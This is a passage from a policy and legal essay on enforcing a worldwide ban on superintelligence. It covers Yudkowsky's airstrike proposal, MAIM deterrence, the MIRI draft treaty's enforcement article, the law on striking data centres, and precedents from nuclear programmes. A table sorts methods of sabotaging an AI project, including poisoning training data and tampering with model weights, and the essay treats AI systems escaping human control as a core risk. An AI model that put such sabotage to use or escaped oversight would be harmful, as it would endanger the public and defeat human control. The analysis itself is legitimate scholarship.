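In *TIME* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, members should fear a shooting war less than a broken moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of one.

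*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* considers a case in which North Korea steals chips and builds a data centre that nobody can monitor. Diplomats would tell its leaders that they were terrifying the United States and China, and that they had to shut the site down or lose it to conventional weapons. Yudkowsky does not think North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because that would end badly for its leaders, but he would accept that risk if there were one. He sees no reason to use nuclear weapons on a data centre when a conventional missile would do, and he considers the taboo against their first use one of the great achievements since the Second World War.

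He is probably right that North Korea's leaders want to survive. But a 2022 North Korean law allows a nuclear response to an attack on the country's important strategic targets, and the government might well count a secret AI project as one. Its leaders might also mistake the first missile for the start of an invasion. The threat would be much safer if they believed the attack would be limited to the data centre.

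Yudkowsky spells this out because wars can start when one government misreads another's warning. He cites the view that in 1939 Hitler read Britain's polite warnings about Poland without letting diplomats explain them, and took them as conciliatory. He thinks Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

The two cases support him to different degrees. In July 1990 the American ambassador told Saddam that the United States had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait, so a plainer warning might have deterred him. Britain publicly promised in March 1939 to support Poland, but Hitler had watched British leaders give way at Munich the year before and doubted that they would fight. Clear wording can show where the line is, but a coalition that had let smaller violations pass would have trouble convincing anyone that it would respond to the next one by bombing.

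North Korea is also a favourable case for the threat because the two strongest powers agree, North Korea is weak and depends heavily on one of them, and both powers have already given up what they forbid it to do. These advantages disappear if the United States or China breaks the treaty. The threat would then have to come from a nuclear-armed rival, and the main alternative to Yudkowsky's plan starts from that situation.

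### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into permanent dominance, and that since each side can do this to the other, neither can safely race ahead. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return.

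Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China behind:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds a superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks American AI projects.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

The roles could be reversed, and Delaney thinks Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot compete in AI any other way. His list of possible attacks, in order of severity, starts with hacking and covert sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut a data centre's cables. It then moves to assassinations of researchers, conventional missiles, and finally nuclear weapons, including a high-altitude explosion that would wreck electronics across much of the United States. An attacker would normally start with the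 least severe options and give the other side time to stop.

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will behave like this anyway. A basic form of MAIM needs no treaty, but the paper recommends that states make the arrangement more stable by discussing their red lines, keeping sabotage limited at first, and eventually letting each other carry out inspections.

| | Yudkowsky's proposal | MAIM |
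|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Extinction, whoever builds the machine | A rival's dominance, as well as loss of control |
| Who makes the threat | A coalition that has banned the technology | Each rival against the other |
| What triggers an attack | An unmonitored data centre, after diplomacy fails | A project that looks likely to upset the balance of power |
| Method | A conventional airstrike | Sabotage that can escalate to missiles |
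| The threatener's own AI | Stops at the treaty limits | Continues, within what rivals will tolerate |

Yudkowsky's proposal requires a government to fear superintelligence itself, even one built by an ally or its own scientists. MAIM also works on a government that thinks superintelligence is safe for whoever owns it, because that government still has good reason to fear a rival owning one. This is an advantage, since governments have far more practice at fearing each other than at fearing AI.

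It also means that MAIM may protect people less well from a hostile superintelligence. Delaney notes that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. Two countries that advanced at the same pace would have little reason to sabotage each other, and both could still lose control of what they built. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) partly answer this objection in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect a country that lets AI systems design their successors with little human oversight to alarm even its allies. But the allies would have to believe that the AI itself is dangerous, and Yudkowsky's treaty depends on the same belief.

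### Lines that nobody can see clearly

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD has a clear red line, because everybody knows when a nuclear attack has happened. Under MAIM, states have to choose one moment in a gradual process as the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an "intelligence recursion", when a huge fleet of AI systems begins developing the next generation of AI without human help.

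Abecassis doubts that foreigners could recognise it. Abilities tend to improve together, so a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too. Even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and they can keep improving it after training. A country could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. If the final stage took only days or weeks, its rivals would have no time to react.

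Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections the recursion takes months or years to produce a superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Similarly, Delaney notes that NATO has not said exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia would probably intrude more often if it knew that NATO never would.

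These examples show that a vague threat can prevent a sudden and flagrant act. A collapsing power grid or an intruding jet gives the other side a definite event to respond to. Automated research is growing gradually as a share of ordinary work, so it would be hard to say when it had become an intelligence recursion, and harder still to persuade an alliance to go to war on that basis.

Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is the early, limited attacks. A government that could not describe its line in advance could reveal it by sabotaging a training run and explaining why. That might work if the victim knew who had done it. They say that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing this, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible. That is true, but the owner cannot tell from an anonymous failure in a data centre which activity to give up.

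### Seeing into a rival's laboratory

A rival also has to know what is happening inside the laboratory. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state that needs inspections to see whether anyone has crossed the line cannot yet convincingly threaten to punish them for it. It could threaten other targets, such as ordinary factories, but governments have strong reasons to resist that kind of blackmail.

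Hendrycks and Khoja think that spying would be enough at first, because intelligence agencies routinely watch rival technology and security at most AI laboratories is lax. Inspections could come later, once both sides preferred them to guessing. Much of this is plausible for the United States and China, but it makes MAIM depend on poor security. In a list of what supporters of MAIM might do, Delaney suggests that American laboratories should not aim for the highest level of protection, so that foreign governments can see in and sabotage what they find. The same weaknesses would help criminals steal a powerful model, yet *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep such models from rogue groups.

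A rival could monitor a project closely and still misjudge its significance. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might follow every American training run and see no reason to act. He adds that spies can report what a laboratory is doing much more easily than anyone can predict how an unprecedented machine will affect the balance of power.

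### If sabotage only delays

Specialists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces an actor that the forbidden act will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that it will be worse off even if the act succeeds. MAIM begins as denial, since the sabotage is aimed at the AI project, and becomes punishment if attacks spread beyond it.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well carry on and hope. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a project costs 1 unit and success would be worth 100. Racing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 1%, so the threat of sabotage alone would make the owner stop only if sabotage were at least 99% reliable.

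No published evidence suggests that sabotage is that reliable. A developer whose training run fails can go back to the last saved copy, and hackers would struggle to reach chips that different companies run in different places. Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players acting for the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. He had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stop AI development, though he admits the sample is small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that deterrence would probably slow progress without permanently stopping it.

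Hendrycks and Khoja dispute part of this. Leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of equipment in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of new chips for months or years. A government that tried to protect all of this would have less to spend on research. They add that MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because it might steer a determined state away from the most dangerous methods or gain a few years to negotiate something better.

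That supports MAIM as a way to slow AI projects. It is less convincing as a defence of the word "assured" in the name, because deterrence depended on malfunction being assured. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign to stop Iran's nuclear programme by pre-emption. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 because years of threats had not persuaded Iran to stop enriching uranium, so the campaign is a better example of sabotage than of deterrence.

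Yudkowsky's airstrike is also a threat of denial, and Rehman's objection applies to it, since North Korea would lose its data centre whether it shut the centre down or had it bombed. But the objection is weaker in this case. Under the MIRI draft, a country that complied could still use its chips under supervision, so it would be better off complying than being bombed. A small country with one stolen cluster also has no spare data centres to carry on in.

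### Reasons to strike early

Sabotage works only before the rival finishes its project, and works best before the rival has protected its machines. A country falling behind therefore has a reason to attack early, possibly on bad information, while the leader has a reason to hide and fortify its project. If laboratories became very hard to hack or sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, a situation *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable.

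Rehman and colleagues warn of premature attacks, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns of sudden advances that catch governments by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might give up hope of disrupting its rivals' projects and start a preventive war. In their view, agreed steps of escalation and some openness would at least give leaders other options.

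The incentives would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM, but it is less clear whether the proposal weakens them. Inspections and regular talks probably would. Treating sabotage as a normal part of relations between nuclear powers might strengthen them, since each government would see ordinary accidents in its data centres as possible attacks.

A different plan, from RAND, would remove the reason to attack early by making attacks less effective. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict over AI by making the systems that support AI more resilient, while American development continues. They draw on the Cold War, when missile submarines became so hard to destroy that a surprise attack made little sense. Their plan conflicts with MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Resilience could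 make war between the United States and China less likely, but it would not stop either country from building a hostile superintelligence.

Delaney has estimated how likely MAIM is to come true as a prediction. He puts the chance that China fears losing its power at about 70%, the chance that it then mounts a campaign that delays American AI by at least six months at 60%, and the chance that the United States then retreats at 60%. Multiplied together, these come to about 25%. They are one person's judgements, and the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. Even so, Delaney takes the strategic logic seriously and thinks it will probably not play out as described.

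### A plan to stop China

The subject moved closer to American policy in 2026, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists. He follows the rivalry between the United States and China through four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it.

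Stokes recommends an exercise to explore when and how American leaders might intervene to keep China from building AGI, with options ranging from diplomacy to attack. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and that missiles and bombs are the final and most dangerous option. Stokes asks officials to study an attack in advance, though the headline makes this sound like a call to bomb China. He also wants diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda.

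Stokes's plan shares MAIM's problem with red lines. He warns that his phases may blur together if AGI is neither discrete nor observable. He also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. That is a sensible correction to more dramatic forecasts, but it weakens the case for war, since bombing a nuclear power is harder to justify when the advantage it would prevent is smaller and slower to arrive.

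The larger weakness is that the threat offers China no safety if it complies. Stokes wants the United States to keep American technology from helping Chinese AI, and to prepare to steal AGI if China gets it first. His recommendations don't commit the United States to stopping its own work in return. A Chinese leader who gave in to such a threat would be accepting second place, with no assurance about how the Americans would use their lead. Although nobody in Washington had made an official threat, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." It warned that such ideas might later become official policy, noting that one of CNAS's founders had gone on to work in the White House.

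A promise of restraint would be hard to make even for a government that meant it. Delaney considers whether the United States could promise not to overthrow China's government once it had a superintelligence. The US government might write the promise into the rules its AI systems follow, and have those systems block any attempt to build a replacement without the rule. He doubts that American leaders would accept such a strict limit on their own power. China would also have to trust that the rule worked, which is again the problem of technical safety.

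### How beliefs about the risk affect the threat

Other governments will believe a threat of war over AI only if they think the threatener considers AI worse than war. A simple model makes this exact. Let p be the threatening government's estimate of the chance that the project causes a catastrophe, and L the number of people who would die in one. Let q be the chance that an attack on the project leads to a major war, and W the number who would die in that. If the attack would remove the danger entirely, it is worth carrying out when

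p × L > q × W

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A catastrophe kills all 8.3 billion people. An attack has a 10% chance of starting a war that kills one billion, so its expected death toll is 100 million.

| Believed chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths without an attack | Expected deaths from attacking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million | 100 million | Attack |
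| 0.5% | 41.5 million | 100 million | Do not attack |

The break-even point is about 1.2%. Two governments with the same weapons, intelligence and concern for human life would reach opposite answers solely because they disagree about AI. A country that wanted to defy the ban would try to work out which kind of government it faced. If it thought the two equally likely, it would put the chance that the threat was empty at 50%.

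Members of a coalition may also disagree about whether to attack. If any member can attack alone, the most worried government decides for all of them, and the others may be drawn into a war they did not think worth fighting. If all members must agree first, the least worried government can block the attack, so the target needs to persuade only that one.

The answer also depends on the target. Suppose attacking a great power carried a 30% chance of a war that would kill three billion people. The expected death toll would rise to 900 million, and even the government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% would hold back. It would also hold back in the original example if an attack reduced the danger by only a tenth, because rebuilding was easy or other projects continued. The attack would then be expected to save 83 million lives and kill 100 million people. Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe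 is nearly certain, would attack in all these cases. This explains why the policy seems obvious to him but reckless to people who accept his reasoning and not his estimate.

MAIM partly avoids this difficulty. Suppose the sceptical government sees a 30% chance that a rival's project will lead to permanent foreign rule, and considers that as bad as losing 500 million lives. Its expected loss is then 150 million lives, so it would attack in the original example despite putting the risk of extinction at only 0.5%. But if it caught up with its rival and the chance of foreign rule fell to 5%, the expected loss would fall to 25 million and the threat of attack would disappear, even though both countries were still building.

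A government that doubts the danger of superintelligence could also pretend to fear it. Its rivals would judge it more by what it allowed at home than by its speeches, and a government that lets its own companies train larger models every year will have trouble convincing anyone that it would risk nuclear war to stop a foreign one. Closing its own largest projects would be far more persuasive, because a government that did not believe in the danger would be unlikely to do that.

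## Attacking a data centre: legality and effect

If a threat to attack a data centre fails, the government that made it must decide whether to carry it out. International law forbids most such attacks, and past raids on nuclear sites suggest that even a successful one may gain only a few years.

### The ban on force and its exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. If bombing a North Korean data centre would be unlawful, officially threatening to bomb it probably would be too.

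The American law scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, list three exceptions:

- the state where the attack takes place consents to it
- the UN Security Council authorises it
- the attacker is defending itself against an armed attack that has begun or is imminent

A Security Council vote would give the firmest legal ground. A government that could not get one would have to rely on self-defence.

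Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which seems to require the victim to wait until it is attacked. Terranova reports in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023) that lawyers widely accept a right to act against an imminent attack as well, though they disagree about what counts as imminent. The classic test comes from a raid in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

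### Is a training run an armed attack?

Most states would recognise an armed attack when troops cross a border, when bombs cause major damage, or when a cyber operation kills people. A training run is a computation that hurts nobody while it lasts. It would do harm only if it produced a superintelligence that was hostile and escaped its makers' control, and the makers may intend none of this. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice looked for evidence that Iran had aimed its mines and missiles at American ships in particular, which suggests that the judges expected an armed attack to be deliberate.

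Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. But they were writing about economic and military rivalry, and did not consider an AI that might kill everyone.

Supporters of a strike have a better argument about timing. Some lawyers, among them Michael Schmitt, hold that a state may act in the last window in which it can still defend itself, even if the attack it fears is some way off. If nobody could fight a superintelligence once it existed, that window would close by the time training ended.

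Israel made a similar argument about Osirak, an Iraqi reactor it bombed on 7 June 1981. It said that the reactor would soon start up, and that bombing it later would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Governments have been less strict since then. Few protested when Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, although their silence is weak evidence that they thought the raid lawful.

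The "last window of opportunity" argument also concerns only when a state may act. The state must still show that an armed attack is coming, and an accident that would kill the people who caused it is hard to class as one.

A government might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a rule if nothing else would avert a grave and imminent peril. But the International Law Commission, which set out the plea in 2001, did not let it excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. Most lawyers count the ban on aggression among those norms.

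A strike justified only as self-defence would therefore probably be illegal under current law. A government that expected extinction might well go ahead anyway, but the illegality would make it harder to get help from allies whose bases or airspace it needed.

### Projects that no government controls

A company or a sect might try to build a superintelligence without its government's knowledge. Some states claim a right to attack a dangerous group in another country, without that country's consent, if the government there is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the group. Terranova traces the idea to the old law of neutrality, which let a country at war pursue its enemy into a neutral state that had failed to keep the enemy out. States used the argument much more after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the United States used it to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria in 2014.

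Terranova cites a count in which ten states, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Turkey and Israel, have endorsed the doctrine explicitly and three more have endorsed it in substance. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected to the doctrine's use in Syria. Russia invoked it in 2002 against Chechen fighters in Georgia, but said in 2014 that an operation in Syria needed the consent of the Syrian government or the approval of the Security Council.

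The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would be little help in justifying an attack on an AI project. It concerns where a state may defend itself, but it still requires an armed attack, and a training run does not become one just because a private company carries it out. The attacking state also decides whether the other government is unable to act, and nobody checks that decision. Terranova, who is mainly concerned with terrorists using AI as a weapon, expects poor countries to suffer most because they are the least able to police advanced technology. She would drop "unable" from the test.

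A government that wanted to shut down a hidden cluster but could not would probably accept foreign help, and its consent would make the operation lawful. The case is harder if the government protects the project, although that protection would mean the project was hardly private.

### Sabotage by computer

Cyber sabotage raises fewer legal problems than bombing. Corn and Jensen know of no rule that forbids it as such, and they think most cyber operations, including disruptive ones, do not count as force. Many lawyers argue that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, did count as force, but no state has said so.

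A common test is whether the effects resemble those of a physical attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes several ways to disable a rival's project, and the test sorts them roughly as follows:

| Method | Does it count as force? |
|---|---|
| Corrupting training data so that the model learns badly | Probably not |
| Bribing an insider to tamper with the model weights | Probably not |
| Knocking out a nearby power plant for a few days | Disputed |
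| Attacking the cooling system so that the chips burn out | Probably |
| Hitting the building with a missile | Yes |

Sabotage below that level may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think this depends on the purpose. Corrupting data may be lawful if the aim is to slow a rival down, but may be unlawful if the aim is to dictate the rival's policy.

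Sabotage meant to enforce a ban works as a warning only if the saboteur tells the target what to stop doing, but this makes the sabotage look much more like coercion. A secret operation would be legally safer, but the target would not learn what to stop doing. The problem is smaller if the target has signed the treaty and broken it, because states may respond to a breach with countermeasures that would otherwise be unlawful, as long as they do not use force.

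### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Arms control treaties usually don't mention military enforcement. Scher and colleagues included it in Article XII of their draft, partly because they think a clear threat deters better and partly because spelling it out let them add limits.

Under Article XII, a member may take protective action when it has "credible evidence" that any state or group is trying to build a superintelligence, or is about to try. It can sabotage the project by cyber means, seize chips, or destroy hardware and particular facilities. It does not need permission from the other members, but it must keep to several conditions:

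- It must first try other means, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council, unless the case is urgent.
- It must limit the harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- It may not use the attack as a pretext for changing the government, taking resources or gaining territory.
- It must publish a statement of its reasons and targets, and of what would make it stop.
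- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the project has ended, once the project's chips have verifiably been given up or destroyed, or once it decides for itself that the threat is over.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If the council finds that an attack was unnecessary, excessive or badly aimed, it can call for sanctions on the attacker or make the attacker give up AI hardware.

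These limits are sensible and would rule out a war of conquest that used AI as an excuse, but the exception for urgent cases is very wide. A large data centre can pass the draft's training limit within hours, so almost any case against one is urgent. The draft also treats any unauthorised run above the limit as an attempt at superintelligence. A literal reading would therefore let a member bomb a company for a training run smaller than the one behind DeepSeek's V3, although the proportionality requirement ought to prevent that.

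The review is weakest for the most dangerous attacks because, as with inspections, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and its Article XII is nearly identical. Both versions cite Article 51 of the Charter and add that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" because a superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly. The newer draft therefore still relies on the contested reading of self-defence. MIRI's May 2026 summary does not mention Article 51, and defends the draft article on the grounds that states acted against threats to their security long before any modern treaty.

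The two versions differ mainly in who supervises. The earlier one set up an international agency to certify that a project had ended, and the council had to report its reviews to a conference of all the members. A majority of the council could also order an inspection. In the newer version, the coalition certifies that a project has ended, the council no longer has to report to the conference, and inspections need consensus. The newer version is probably closer to what the United States and China would accept, but it gives smaller members less protection from them.

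### Why members cannot license an attack on an outsider

Article XII of the MIRI draft works roughly as advance consent among the treaty's members, who agree not to treat a measured protective action as aggression and not to retaliate. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 is a precedent, since it lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the African Union's heads of state must decide together, whereas the MIRI draft lets one member act alone. Lawyers also doubt that earlier consent counts if the government objects at the time of the attack. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

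A state that never signed has not consented at all. Consent makes force lawful only if it comes from the state under attack, and other countries cannot give it for that state. If a hundred governments agreed that anyone might bomb a North Korean data centre, they would give up their own right to complain, but not North Korea's. North Korea could call the raid aggression, lawfully defend itself and ask other countries to help. The draft thus offers the least legal cover for attacks on the states that its military clause is mostly meant for.

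Scher and colleagues list several precedents for protective action: the Security Council's power to authorise force, sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. The Security Council's power is a real legal basis, but the military cases show only that powerful states do such things, not that the law permits them. The list omits the closest match, the attack on the Osirak reactor, which the Security Council condemned.

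### Choosing targets when civilians share the building

A state that may lawfully use force is still limited in what it may attack. The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, regardless of who started the conflict. It divides objects into military objectives and civilian objects, and permits attacks only on military objectives.

According to Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a data centre is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would give the attacker a definite military advantage. A data centre that stores intelligence or runs an army's AI would qualify, but one that holds personnel files on park rangers would not, even if the rangers work for the army. Under the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the building as civilian.

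Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard, told The Intercept that a data centre could become a lawful target if it was currently training a model for military operations, but not merely because it had done so before. The Intercept gives the example of an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana, whose 500,000 chips helped to build Anthropic's model Claude, which American forces reportedly used in their war against Iran.

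Many data centres serve both an army and the public. Lawyers generally agree that this makes the whole building a military objective, but they disagree about whether damage to the civilian servers inside counts when weighing the harm of an attack against its military benefit. The United States and Israel do not count it, at least where the attacker could not hit one part of the building without hitting the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross does count it, and would also expect the attacker to choose a narrower method where feasible, such as a cyber operation against the military's servers alone. On either view, the attacker has to consider people in and near the building.

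Klonowska and Schmitt think that attacking one of several sites that hold the same data brings only a small advantage, so it justifies less harm to civilians.

These rules are poorly suited to enforcing a ban on superintelligence. Suppose a company is training a forbidden model in a data centre that no army uses. The site contributes nothing to military action, so it would seem to be a civilian object however dangerous the model is. Planned military use also counts, so the attacker could argue that the government intends to use the superintelligence as a weapon, but it would need good evidence. The law would give a stronger basis for bombing a data centre that helps with an army's logistics than for bombing one where a company is training a model that might end the human race. Governments wrote these rules to keep war away from civilian life and did not foresee a civilian project that could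 threaten everyone.

The same rules protect the engineers. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) explains that civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the Red Cross's test, work counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Training a commercial model meets none of these conditions, so killing AI researchers, which is on Delaney's list of possible attacks, would be unlawful in nearly every case.

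### The strikes of March 2026

Until 2026 nobody had much evidence of what happens when a military attacks a large commercial data centre. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and on 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting such sites.

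Amazon told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water used to fight the fires had caused more damage. Banks, payment services and delivery apps failed across the region. Amazon urged customers to copy their data to other parts of the world. Klonowska and Schmitt found that the sites in the Emirates were still not working normally on 11 March. According to the digital rights group SMEX, later Iranian attacks did more damage in Bahrain in March and April, and Amazon said that restoring everything would probably take months.

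Iran said that the data centres it struck supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. No public evidence shows that any army was using them, and the United States generally requires its contractors to keep government data on American soil or on its own bases. If no army was using the centres, the strikes were unlawful. They also encouraged similar attacks. Hickey and colleagues cite reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. An Iranian news agency then listed dozens of other technology sites in the region that it considered fair targets.

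The attacks show that a few cheap drones can put a modern data centre out of action for weeks. They are weaker evidence that such an attack would stop an AI project. The targets were general cloud sites, whose customers suffered because they needed nearby, uninterrupted service. A developer in the middle of a long training run can tolerate an interruption much better than a bank can, as long as the developer has a saved copy of the run and somewhere else to continue it.

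There is also no evidence that the strikes hindered the American or Israeli military. UNIDIR points out that a country's computing may be spread across several neutral states, so an attacker might have to bomb those states to cut it off completely.

### What bombing did to nuclear programmes

The best evidence on whether force can stop a whole programme comes from nuclear cases. Israel destroyed its target at Osirak in a couple of minutes and lost no aircraft. For years people cited the raid as proof that a well-aimed strike can keep a dictator from getting nuclear weapons.

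Historians have since become much more doubtful. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which drew on Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the raid and started one in secret because of it. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though former colleagues have disputed much of what he says.

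The raid helped by pushing Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was slower and harder, and the secret programme was badly run. Braut-Hegghammer nevertheless concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later. Defeat in the 1991 Gulf War stopped it, and inspectors with sweeping powers then found and dismantled the hidden sites.

Syria is better evidence that bombing can work. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and as far as anyone knows Syria never built another. But Syria had depended on North Korean help, had little expertise of its own, and fell into civil war four years later.

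Iran was a much larger target. The MIRI team cites the repeated sabotage of its nuclear programme as an example of how the world can treat a country that pursues forbidden technology. Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, and Iran replaced them within about a year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. A leaked early American intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

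The estimates differ partly because the strikes made it harder to tell what was left. Before the war, the agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the way to weapons grade. Within two weeks of the American strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer say where the uranium was. In the following months, satellite images showed digging at a deeply buried site near Natanz. Eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. That war had other aims too, but the first strikes do not seem to have settled the matter.

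The 1998 bombing of Iraq, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, also left the attackers without inspectors to monitor the programme. Inspectors left just before the bombing began, and Iraq did not let any back in for almost four years. This is a serious drawback for Article XII, because an attack is supposed to end when somebody verifies that the project has ended. The loss would be smaller if the target had never admitted inspectors.

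### How AI differs

Bombing is unlikely to destroy an AI project's model weights, because the project can keep copies in several cities. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. Iran's enriched uranium, which fits in a few dozen containers, was hard to find even though it could not be copied.

AI chips are expensive and fragile, and a large data centre is a conspicuous target. *Superintelligence Strategy* observes that no one can currently defend such a building from hypersonic missiles. Iran could replace the centrifuges that Stuxnet wrecked because it makes its own, but very few countries could replace destroyed AI chips. Under the treaty, the few factories that make the best chips would not supply the project. Scher and colleagues would also let the Executive Council cap the world's yearly chip production, so that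 no member could stockpile chips before leaving.

This is the best reason to expect more from bombing a data centre than from bombing a reactor. How much more depends on what the attacker is trying to prevent. At 10^15 useful operations a second, one H100 does about 3.2 × 10^22 in a year. The number of chips that can survive if the project is to need at least a year for a given run is therefore:

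surviving chips = size of the run ÷ (3.2 × 10^22)

For a project that starts with 100,000 H100s, this gives:

| Run the attacker wants to delay by a year | Chips that can survive | Share the attack must destroy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations (the MIRI limit) | About 32 | 99.97% |
| 10^27 operations (Aguirre's cap) | About 32,000 | 68% |

No air force could guarantee the first result, because 32 chips fit in four servers. A country that knows where the buildings are could easily achieve the second. Bombing is therefore a poor way to enforce the MIRI limit itself, but it might still prevent a superintelligence from being built if that takes far more than 10^24 operations.

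The delay also shrinks if research continues. Suppose an attack destroys nine-tenths of a project's chips, and the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year. The project then gets back to where it was in about two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1) without buying any new chips. A small state working alone would make slower progress, unless it could use research published elsewhere.

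A government that had lost one large data centre would probably not build another in the open. Iraq and Iran both moved work to places that were harder to find, and an AI project could divide its remaining chips among ordinary-looking buildings too small for satellites to pick out. This would slow the project, because training a model across distant sites is less efficient. But the attacker would have used its best opportunity on the visible site, and would then face a more determined government that had learned what to hide. If Iraq is a guide, a country that had pursued AI mainly for its economy might start treating it as a matter of survival.

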